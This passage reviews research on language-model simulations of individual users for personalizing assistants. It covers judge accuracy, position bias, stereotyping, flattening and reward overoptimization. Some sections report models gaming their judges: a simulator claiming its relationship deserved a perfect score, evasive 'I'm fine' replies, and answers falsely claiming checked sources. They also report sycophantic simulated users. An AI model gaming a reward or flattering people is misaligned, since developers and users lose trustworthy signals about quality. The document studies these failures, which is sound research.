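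To see how a person's own inconsistency limits these scores, suppose that Ruth's recorded choice matches her settled preference 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent are slips. A simulation that always knows her settled preference will then score 90 per cent. If a weaker simulation scores 70 per cent, the share q of settled preferences that it gets right follows from

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.7

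The second term covers the cases where the simulation is wrong, Ruth slips, and the two agree by accident. Solving for q gives 0.75, so the simulation correctly predicts about three quarters of her settled preferences. This assumes that her slips are unrelated to the simulation's mistakes, which is only roughly true because both are more likely when two answers are close.

Nobody can observe a settled preference directly, so researchers ask the same person twice. In this example, each of Ruth's verdicts matches her settled preference 90 per cent of the time, so a perfect simulation of that preference would agree with her 90 per cent of the time. Her own two verdicts would agree only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. A very good simulation could therefore exceed the self-consistency ceiling, although the ceiling is still a fair standard.

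The ceiling also depends on how long researchers wait before asking again. In PRISM-X, participants' rankings and ratings from the same round correlated at τ = 0.57 and had the same favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. Participants could remember their rankings while rating, so they would probably have agreed with themselves less after a week.

### GPT-4 and strangers given the same profile

The models that Dong and colleagues tested are now well out of date, but the researchers also gave the task to people. They took a sample of 300 answers to OpinionQA's survey questions and recruited 30 crowdworkers. Three workers guessed each answer after reading the same profile of the respondent that GPT-4 was given. The workers' majority vote was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for GPT-4 and 59.6 per cent for individual workers.

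So the low score is not unique to language models. A profile of traits such as age, religion and party doesn't give people or models enough information to predict many of someone's judgments. But the crowdworkers answered only survey questions, so we don't know how well they would have chosen between an assistant's answers.

GPT-4's score on PRISM is higher partly because Dong and colleagues left the hardest pairs out of the main test. They treated two answers as tied, and dropped the pair, if the participant's scores for them were within 10 points. They also dropped answers in which a model refused to respond. These exclusions may help explain why o3, a newer model, reached only 66.2 per cent on a different sample of PRISM. A judge that supplies training data also has to compare close pairs.

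#### Keeping only the certain verdicts

Dong and colleagues set the threshold for high certainty at 80 out of 100. They also repeated the test with a profile containing only the person's religion. The table shows how GPT-4 did in each case.

| Test and profile | Verdicts with high certainty | Accuracy when certain (%) | Accuracy otherwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, nine traits | 120 of 991 | 90.8 | 70.3 |
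| PRISM, religion only | 92 of 995 | 88.0 | 71.1 |
| OpinionQA, ten traits | 480 of 3,015 | 80.4 | 60.2 |
| OpinionQA, religion only | 10 of 3,015 | 40.0 | 58.9 |

Discarding the uncertain PRISM verdicts would leave about one verdict in eight, and roughly nine in ten of those would be right.

But the second row suggests that most of those verdicts depend little on the user. GPT-4 was certain nearly as often, and nearly as accurate, when all it knew about participants was their religion. Its overall accuracy was about 73 per cent with either profile. It was probably certain about the pairs in which one answer is better for almost anyone. An assistant trained on those pairs would learn what most people like. The filter would probably have removed the evidence of how Ruth differs from most people.

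On the survey questions, GPT-4's certainty did depend on the profile. When the profile included only religion, GPT-4 was certain about 10 answers instead of 480, which is how a good filter should behave when the profile is uninformative.

The threshold also means different things for different models. Cohere's Command R+ model reported high certainty on only two of its 3,015 survey verdicts. GPT-3.5 reported high certainty on nearly all of its verdicts, and those verdicts were no more accurate than the rest. A developer would have to check a model's stated certainty against some real choices before relying on it.

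### GPT-4o's verdicts in PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-4o's rankings with those of 497 participants over 1,855 rounds, excluding rounds in which an assistant failed to answer. The table gives the results for both versions of the twin experiment.

| Source of the ranking | τ with the participant's ranking | Pairs in the same order (%) | Same favourite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 50 | 25 |
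| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56 | 32.3 |
| One average ranking for everybody | about 0.18 | 59 | 31 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61 | 40.1 |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79 | 68.8 |

The third column follows from τ. If a developer turned GPT-4o's rankings into training pairs, about two in five pairs would have the wrong answer marked as chosen, compared with one in five if the pairs came from the participant's own ratings.

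The row for one average ranking is calculated from Kirk and colleagues' estimates of how often each assistant beats each other one. It shows how often a simulation would agree with the real person if it ignored the user and always ranked the assistant personalized by training first, then the pooled, generic and prompted ones. GPT-4o did only slightly better than this rule when it had a profile and four full transcripts, and worse when it held its own conversations. The comparison puts GPT-4o at a slight disadvantage, since nobody would know the average ranking without asking people first.

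GPT-4o had a clearer advantage at picking the participant's favourite, at 40.1 per cent against 31. Some of that advantage may come from the transcripts rather than the profile, because any reader could mark down an assistant that misunderstood a question or gave a dull answer. Swapping in another participant's profile would show how much the right profile contributed.

In the version where GPT-4o held its own conversations, which is closer to how developers use simulated users, it ranked exchanges the participant never had. A language model scored how natural the users' messages were from 1 to 10, and participants averaged 7.28 while GPT-4o averaged 2.27. GPT-4o also flattered and agreed with the assistants much more than participants did, with an average sycophancy score of 3.41 against 1.18. The assistants were more opinionated and more specific with GPT-4o than with people, and somewhat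 more sycophantic. Giving GPT-4o the participant's real opening message made little difference to its accuracy.

#### Position bias

Kirk and colleagues shuffled the four assistants, so each position should have produced the favourite a quarter of the time. Participants came close to this, ranking the first assistant best in 24.1 per cent of rounds and the last best in 28.6 per cent. When GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, it ranked the first best in 33.8 per cent of rounds and the last best in 15.0 per cent. After its own conversations, it ranked the first best in 44.9 per cent and the last best in 7.2 per cent, so an assistant was about six times as likely to win if its conversation came first in the prompt rather than last.

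Shuffling evens this out only over many rounds. To correct a single verdict, the developer would have to show the judge the same four conversations in several orders and average the rankings. Four orders are enough to put each assistant in each position once, but they require four rankings instead of one.

### Why the average can be right when individuals are wrong

Kirk and colleagues also combined all the rankings into one estimate of each assistant's strength, the probability that a user ranks it first. The estimates from GPT-4o's rankings correlated with those from the participants' rankings at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the participants' conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. Each correlation covered only four assistants, which makes a high figure easier to reach. But the two sets of estimates also typically differed by only about one percentage point, on strengths that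 ranged from 17 to 31 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that individual errors cancel. Say that 60 per cent of users prefer assistant X to assistant Y, and a judge gets each user's preference right 61 per cent of the time. The judge will name X in

0.60 × 0.61 + 0.40 × 0.39 = 52 per cent of cases

That is a small majority, but with 1,855 verdicts it would identify the more popular assistant about 97 times in 100, even though the judge can be wrong about two users in five.

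Random errors would also have shrunk X's lead, though, from 20 points to about 4. GPT-4o's estimates did not shrink this way, so it was not just reproducing each participant's judgments with random errors. Its rankings seem to have reflected preferences that participants had in common. Kirk and colleagues found that it tended to favor longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations about as much as the participants did. A judge with those general preferences can reproduce the average ranking without any information about Ruth.

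*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) sets out a design for testing two different abilities in recommender-system evaluation. It compares a model's ratings with each user's own, item by item, then separately checks whether the two sets of ratings rank the competing systems in the same order.

A developer who wants to know which of several assistants the public will prefer may need only the second kind of agreement, but training an assistant for Ruth requires the first. Even the average ranking was wrong in one place. When GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, it ranked the pooled assistant above the personalized one, the reverse of the participants' order. The real gap between the two was tiny, but the error matters because a researcher in this field would use the simulation to find out whether personalization improves on pooled training.

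### Newer models and individual ratings

Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simple prompt, and they note that more advanced simulations may do better. In tests by He and colleagues, prompted judges, including some from 2025, also improved by only a few points when given a person's own examples.

The most recent test on individuals is *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), which used the ratings of 321 Japanese high-school students. The students had answered biology questions, read feedback written by a language model, and rated it from 1 to 3 on six criteria, such as clarity. The study tested how well six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, predicted the ratings.

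For many of the models, the correlation between predicted and real ratings was about 0.1 without examples of the student's ratings, even when the models had the student's answers to a personality test and a questionnaire about studying biology. Adding six of the student's earlier ratings raised the correlation in every case. The highest was 0.479, from Gemini 3.5 Flash with those ratings and the personality test.

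That is a real improvement, but it may not help much with training. Furuhashi and colleagues computed the correlation over all students together, so a model could raise it by learning that one student gives everything a 3 and another is harsh. That doesn't help predict which of two answers the harsh student would prefer.

The same models predicted average ratings better than individual ones. Furuhashi and colleagues averaged the ratings for each type of feedback on each criterion, and GPT-5's averages correlated with the students' at 0.638 without any information about the students. For the larger models, adding examples often lowered this correlation, even though the same examples improved predictions for individuals. A developer who tuned the prompt on group results could therefore remove the examples that help predict each person's ratings.

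Newer models are also better at predicting what a group agrees on. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared automatic judges with the majority vote of human annotators. GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.48 with an extra prompt sentence telling it to be more conservative, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. Expert annotators averaged 0.724 with one another, so GPT-5.5 was at 82 per cent of the human level. These results don't show how well the models predict one person's preferences.

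A simulation's judgments can also be inconsistent with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) audited models' preferences between items at different prices and found that the results depended on how the question was asked and which model answered. People are inconsistent about prices too, so the paper argues that the useful comparison is whether a model is more inconsistent than the people it stands in for.

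### Simulators trained on what people write

Several teams have trained models specifically to act as users, which might work better than prompting an assistant to play one. Most of this work measures whether the model writes or behaves like a person, and very little measures whether it correctly predicts what a particular person would choose.

#### HumanLM

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating individuals. Its model takes a profile of a real user and a post, news item or email, and writes a predicted reply from that user. It first reasons about the user's likely stance, emotion, values and so on. In training, a judge model compares these guesses with the user's real reply, and GRPO reinforces the better ones.

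Predicting what a real person would write is very hard. On six collections of real replies, HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 when another judge model scored how well its text matched the content of the person's reply. The small Qwen model it was trained from scored 9.5.

In a live test, 111 people described their values and ways of communicating, replied to a Reddit post, and compared their reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was the most similar according to 41.4 per cent of them, compared with 33.3 per cent in an even split. Wu and colleagues report both 55.9 and 68.6 per cent as the share who found it "mostly similar" or closer, but only 55.9 per cent corresponds to a whole number of the 111 participants.

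These participants judged simulations of themselves, which is rare in studies. But they judged the wording and content of a reply, not a choice between answers. They also didn't see another participant's reply for comparison, so some of the similarity may come from reactions many people had to the same post.

The team had first tried training on synthetic replies. In the blog post *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe training one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones. The training score rose steadily on the synthetic replies but barely moved on the real ones, so the synthetic results alone would have made the method appear to work. Real commenters mocked the poster or explained how voting on Reddit distorts discussion, while the synthetic ones agreed or disagreed for much the same few reasons.

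#### Turing-RL

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simulator to write messages that pass for a particular user's. A judge model reads the user's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated, and rates which is more likely to be real. The simulator earns more reward the better it fools the judge. The researchers capped the reward because in early trials the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

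Human judges mistook the simulated message for the real one 57 per cent of the time (±5 points) on PRISM conversations and 50 per cent of the time on Reddit comments. A simulated message can pass this test without saying what the user said. In one version of the PRISM test, simulated messages scored an average of only 4.7 per cent for similarity in content to the real ones.

The judges were strangers reading a user's history, and nobody measured whether the simulation's preferences matched the user's. A simulated Ruth that types "ok but where's that from" would look authentic to them, but it could still pick the blog over the tax office when the real Ruth would not.

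#### The sim-to-real study and OdysSim

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The people and simulators played airline or shop customers and dealt with the same AI agent on the same 165 tasks. The researchers combined six measures into a score out of 100. Four cover behaviour, such as how users share information and react to errors. The other two cover how users rate the agent and how often it succeeds with them.

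The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A version of HumanLM trained on Reddit opinions scored 46.9, though customer service is very different from its training data. Outside the GPT series, models with greater general ability were not reliably better at simulating users. When the researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

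Simulated customers made the agent's job too easy. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and it was polite three times as often. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did in the same conversations, by about 55 per cent of the scale.

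The main limit for personalization is that the behaviour scores compare averages. A simulator could match how often people are rude without correctly predicting which people are rude. The human participants were also acting out tasks that weren't their own, so even their ratings reflect how they felt about those tasks.

Members of the same team then built their own simulator. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, and then on 23 tasks that involve simulating people. It averaged 64.6 on those tasks, close to the much larger GPT-5.5 (65.2) and Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5). On the airline and shop tasks, its reactions scored 93.2, compared with 93.5 for people, although DeepSeek-V3.1 scored slightly higher overall.

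Some early gains in training were not real. In one task, the model learned to say during the dialogue that its relationship with the other speaker deserved a perfect score. The researchers detected such tricks in 20 to 25 per cent of its conversations and added a penalty that nearly eliminated them. In another task, where the judge subtracted points for mistakes, the model started giving replies like "I'm fine", which contain little that could be wrong.

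Most of the 23 tasks concern conversation, role-play or reasoning about other people's beliefs. AlignX, which uses forum discussions and answers marked as preferred, comes closest to testing whether a model can predict a user's choice. The new model scored 72.6 on AlignX, compared with 71.6 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A Qwen assistant of the same size that had not been trained as a simulator scored 68.6.

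## Stereotyped and flattened simulations of individuals

A simulated user's mistakes about a person often follow a pattern. One is stereotyping, in which a judge assigns someone the supposed taste of their group. For example, Ruth's profile gives her age as 61, and a judge might pick the answer with no technical terms because it associates older people with plain language. Another is flattening, in which simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. Nearly all of a thousand simulated users might like the same friendly, balanced answer when real users would be more divided, even if most of them liked it too.

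### One guess for a hundred people

Suppose 100 people have the same age, sex, education and occupation, and 60 of them prefer answer A to answer B on some question, while 40 prefer B. A judge given only their demographics cannot distinguish between them, so it can do no better than to pick A every time, which is correct for 60 of them. But this makes the simulated group unanimous, and the judge is wrong about the same 40 people whenever the question recurs.

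Extra verdicts don't help those 40 people, because a judge that sees only demographics would pick A every time, and each verdict would train their assistants in the wrong direction. Extra verdicts would help if the judge were right 60 per cent of the time about each person and its errors were independent. The majority of 101 verdicts would then be right about 98 per cent of the time.

The judge could restore the variety by picking A at random 60 per cent of the time. The simulated group would then split as the real one does, but accuracy would fall to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent, because the random picks would not depend on what each person prefers.

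The same rule also exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose only 40 people in a second group of 100 prefer A, so the judge picks B for all of them. The share who prefer A differs by 20 percentage points between the real groups, but by 100 between the simulated ones.

### Both errors in data on real people

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this using 14,000 personas built from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They had two models answer 15 attitude questions as each person, then compared the models' answers with the person's own and with an estimate of the typical answer for someone with that profile.

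| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation due to the profile, as a share of all human variation | 19% | 62% | 47% |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the person's own answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The profile affected the simulated answers two to three times as much as the real ones. Running the same persona repeatedly added variation equal to only 12 per cent of what the profile leaves unexplained in real people, and such random variation wouldn't identify anyone's actual opinion.

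The models also tended to rely on whichever part of the profile was closest in meaning to the question. For Ruth, they might answer every question involving numbers based solely on her job as a bookkeeper.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested for flattening and stereotyping separately. Each simulation, called a digital twin, was prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 new measures, such as willingness to share an article.

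To test for stereotyping, Peng and colleagues compared each full twin with a version that had only 14 demographic details. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twin's answers differed from the demographic version's by 0.13 on average and from the person's own by 0.25. The full twin should be somewhat closer to the demographic version, since both run on the same model and people's answers contain noise, but adding hundreds of personal answers still changed the twin's responses surprisingly little.

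### Where the errors come from

#### Thin personas

Many personas contain little besides demographics. In a review of 83 persona prompts, *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) classed 52 per cent of the personal information as demographic, with age, name and occupation the most common details. A judge given only these details is in the same position as the judge that picks A for everybody.

#### Text written from outside the group

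*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) traces stereotyping to models' training text. People rarely mention their own demographics when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone outside the group. A model prompted with that phrase may therefore imitate what outsiders think of blind people.

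The researchers tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered as members of each group. For the question "What is it like to be [identity] in American society today?", the researchers compared each model's answers with the participants' on six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons per identity. The simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of the border.

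The pattern did not appear when the task was to explain whether a message was toxic. Choosing between an assistant's answers is more like that task than like describing one's life, so this error may matter less for training data.

Judges can still stereotype when they rate text. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* compared 23 models' ratings with those of real annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did. Telling the assistant models to judge as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times the real difference. A female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039, even though women rated comments almost the same as the average annotator did.

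People who check simulations for realism may miss stereotypes. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones.

#### Training as an assistant

All four models that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested also gave less varied answers than people did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

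The researchers blame the basic training objective, which rewards a model for producing likely text, but that explanation seems incomplete. A model does best on this objective by matching the proportions in its training text, so if writers are split 60 to 40 on a question, its answers should be too.

Later comparisons suggest that the flattening comes from the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a base model gave 9.26 distinct answers out of ten on average, while the assistant version of the same model gave 3.58. Those were factual questions, for which uniform answers are often good. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found the same effect on survey questions, where a simulation should reproduce the variety in people's answers. Training on example responses removed about half of the spread in a model's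 survey answers and improved its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The next stage, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, is usually blamed for flattening, but in this model it restored a little of the spread.

*SimBench* (2025) found that assistant training made models better at simulating answers to questions on which people agree, but worse on questions that divide them. Personalization is mostly about questions that divide people.

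Training a model to be an assistant may also contribute to stereotyping. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, adding a demographic profile moved base models' ratings closer to every group's real ratings. Adding one to the assistant versions moved their ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, but further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women.

### The simulated conversations in PRISM-X

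Kirk and colleagues also compared the messages that GPT-4o wrote in PRISM-X's twin experiment with those of the real participants. They turned each message into an embedding and measured the distance between every pair of users. Simulated users were much closer together than real ones. In each of the four kinds of conversation, a statistic comparing the two sets of distances was above 0.90, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, the subject on which real people varied most.

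The simulated users also raised different subjects from the real participants, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK, even though the simulated users had the same instruction to discuss something controversial. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes models less likely to raise such topics. Some of the difference arose because participants also discussed events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. An assistant trained on the simulated conversations would get little training on subjects its users care about.

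A language model then scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 for how much they repeated the persona. Simulated users averaged 3.62 and real users 1.36. For example, a simulated Ruth might open with "As a retired bookkeeper who values sources…", while the real Ruth would ask about magnesium without the introduction. Simulated users also volunteered more about themselves (3.93 against 2.54) and tried harder to befriend the assistant (4.43 against 2.22).

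Real participants became slightly friendlier after the assistant did, but the simulated users stayed about equally friendly however the assistant behaved. A developer couldn't use these simulated users to learn whether Ruth finds a chatty assistant charming or tiresome.

### Speakers whom the default user doesn't resemble

A simulated user with no persona still resembles some people more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers of an online shop. Each person talked to a GPT-4o agent to complete four of 18 tasks, such as exchanging a lamp. GPT-4o also played a customer on the same tasks, with no name or background.

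The tasks had six levels of difficulty. At each level, the researchers calculated the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulated customer and its success rate with a group of people. The table shows the average gap for each group. A smaller gap means that the simulation better predicted the agent's success rate with that group. African American Vernacular English is a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

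| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18 to 34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18 to 34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |

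The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and, among the younger groups, for Indian participants as well. The result for India is less certain because each of the younger groups had about 40 people, or roughly 27 conversations per level. At that size, chance alone would produce a gap of about seven points even with a perfect simulation. The American comparison across all ages is based on more than twice as many people, but its two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't separate their effects.

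Simulated customers were also too polite, using words such as "please" or "sorry" in 39 per cent of their messages, compared with 20 per cent for people. When Seshadri and colleagues told the model to be less polite, the gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indians, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city had even more mixed effects. The gap shrank by 7.9 points for India, barely changed for Nigeria and grew by 8.6 points for Kenya. All these figures concern whether an agent completes a task. The study did not measure how well the simulation predicted which answers people like.

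### How well the remedies work

#### Richer personas

Longer personas might help if thin ones are part of the problem. In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a tree of 8,496 human attributes from conversations between people and chatbots. Their system draws basic facts such as age and occupation from fixed tables, so that the language model can't default to the characters it generates most often. The system then adds about 200 more attributes one at a time, keeping each consistent with those before it, and deliberately includes some that have little to do with the basic facts.

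The researchers generated 100 citizens for each of six countries and compared their answers to six World Values Survey questions with those of the real population. They used the same 0-to-1 statistic as in the PRISM-X comparison, with lower values being better. Averaged over the countries, it was 0.57 for a short prompt about the country, 0.37 for personas from an earlier system called OpenCharacter, and 0.32 for DeepPersona. Most of the improvement therefore came with OpenCharacter's shorter personas. In a separate test of personalized answers, going from 250 attributes to 300 made the results worse.

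This is reasonable evidence that detail makes an invented population more like a real one, but no real person checked a simulation of themselves. Two hundred invented facts about a 61-year-old woman would make her distinctive, but they wouldn't make her an accurate simulation of Ruth.

A simulation of a real user needs true details about that user. Putting all 500 of a person's answers in the prompt raised the digital twins' accuracy only from 0.746 with demographics alone to 0.748. Accuracy was 0.734 with no information and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between twins and people rose more, from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with all 500 answers.

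Correlation is more relevant to personalization because it measures whether the simulation distinguishes between people. Suppose two people rate an answer 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows who liked the answer more. True details therefore help, though a correlation of 0.197 is still low.

#### Profiles taken from real behaviour

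*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) based its simulations on how people write. GPT-4o read the chats of 7,275 WildChat users and wrote up to 15 instructions for imitating each user, such as "Avoid using terminal punctuation in one-line responses", with examples quoted from the user's messages. GPT-4o then played the user in a new conversation about the same problem as a real conversation. A GPT-4o judge compared the two on five aspects, including patience, spelling and the order in which the user gave information.

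The profiles raised the share of matches from 24.2 to 45.3 per cent. On the four aspects that concern manner, the rate rose from between 6 and 8 per cent to between 26 and 39 per cent. Knowledge of the subject matched about 93 per cent of the time with or without a profile.

The examples may also protect against caricature. Zhu and colleagues observed that the model could overdo a trait when given only an instruction, while quotations showed it how far to go. When they told one Llama model to act "extremely distraught" without quotations, it wrote stage directions about sobbing.

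The improvement is probably smaller for conversations that the profile writer hasn't seen. In 530 of the 600 tests, the profile drew on the conversation that the model was meant to reproduce. The researchers removed the profile's quotations from that conversation but kept the instructions based on it. They also didn't try another user's profile as a control.

A profile of this kind may capture how Ruth types, but her past choices are better evidence of which answers she prefers.

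Models can also be trained on real people's responses, but results so far conflict. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), this training brought the variety of a model's written responses closer to that of people's, and more consistently than prompting did. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, training on real survey answers raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points but usually narrowed the spread of answers further. The example of the 100 people would suggest the second result, since a model that can't tell them apart scores best by always giving the majority's answer.

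#### Leaving demographics out

The simplest remedy is to delete the demographic details, which may reduce accuracy only slightly. *PHORECAST* (2025), which tested predictions of how individuals respond to public health messages, found that hiding seven demographic fields at random lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. In PRISM-X, the assistants prompted with demographics alone averaged 52 out of 100, about seven points below the generic assistant, though answer length may explain part of the gap.

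Deleting Ruth's details doesn't make a judge neutral, however, because it may then judge as someone else would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, assistant models with no profile agreed more closely with White annotators than with Black or Asian ones, and more closely with college graduates than with people with less education.

When a detail is removed, the remaining ones can also take over its influence. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute from their personas, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. If the developer deletes Ruth's age, the word "retired" in her profile could still influence the simulation in a similar way.

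## What happens when the assistant is optimized too hard against the simulated user

Suppose the word "retired" in Ruth's profile still leads the judge to favour answers without technical terms. If the judge only chooses between finished answers, Ruth will sometimes get a plainer one than she wanted. Training the assistant on the judge's verdicts can do more damage, because it keeps pushing the assistant towards whatever scores higher. The assistant may first drop drug names, then links, then anything that looks technical. Its score will keep rising even as Ruth likes the answers less, which is called overoptimization.

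### How the score and the true value come apart

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) carefully measured overoptimization, which researchers had often seen before. Human verdicts were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one, treating its "gold" score as the truth.

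The small models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the benefit. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 with about 150 answers per prompt. Doubling β halves the peak score and moves the peak to about six answers per prompt.

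Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores are still better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that something else must be involved, such as errors with a different distribution.

The gold score came from a model, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) did ask people in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small Qwen model to predict the next line of everyday conversations, and a judge model scored how well each prediction matched the meaning and content of the real line. During training, the score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 if the model reasoned before answering.

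Two annotators then compared predicted lines with real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural. Before training, they chose the model's line 36.5 per cent of the time. After training on the judge's scores, the model's lines were wordy and full of needless affirmations, and the annotators never chose them. Training on the real lines instead raised the figure to 47.3 per cent, so the problem was the judge's scores, not the task. But the judge was a small model, and a stronger one might have been harder to exploit.

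### Best-of-n with a flawed judge

A judge that is usually right can still make the results worse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the value of the assistant's answers to Ruth and the simulated Ruth's scores both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is 0.3. This judge orders about 60 per cent of random pairs correctly, close to GPT-4o's 61 per cent in PRISM-X after reading the participants' conversations.

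When the judge picks the best of n answers, the winning score averages m_n, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. This is 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.42 for 8, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. An answer's expected value to Ruth is 0.3 times its score, so the winner's value to her averages 0.3 · m_n, which keeps rising slowly as n increases.

Now let 2 per cent of the answers carry a trick. They end with "Checked against trusted medical sources" but give no source. The judge always scores these answers above the rest, and Ruth values them at −1. The chance that none of the n answers carries the trick is 0.98ⁿ, so the expected value of the winner becomes

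0.98ⁿ × 0.3 · m_n − (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

| Answers to choose from | Value to Ruth without the trick | Chance that the trick appears and wins | Value to Ruth with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 8% | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 15% | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 28% | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 73% | −0.53 |

The best choice is six answers, which gives 0.22. With 64, Ruth would be better off with an answer picked at random.

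The judge's scores don't reveal this. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the winner of best-of-n beats a fresh answer from the same model with probability n/(n + 1) by the reward model's own scores, which is 98 per cent for 64 answers. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal it either. Only about 4 per cent of random pairs include an answer with the trick, so the trick lowers the judge's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

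### Why one person's reward may fail sooner

A reward model fitted to one person has less data to train on. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of any size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four times as much new data substantially improved the gold score, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists limited data among the conditions that make reward models easier to exploit.

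The threshold of 2,000 comparisons doesn't transfer directly to Ruth's 12. Gao and colleagues trained whole reward models, while per-user methods fit only a few weights, partly to avoid the overfitting that *One Adapts to Any* warns of. These methods can learn fewer odd errors, but any error in the shared features remains, and Ruth has made too few comparisons to correct it.

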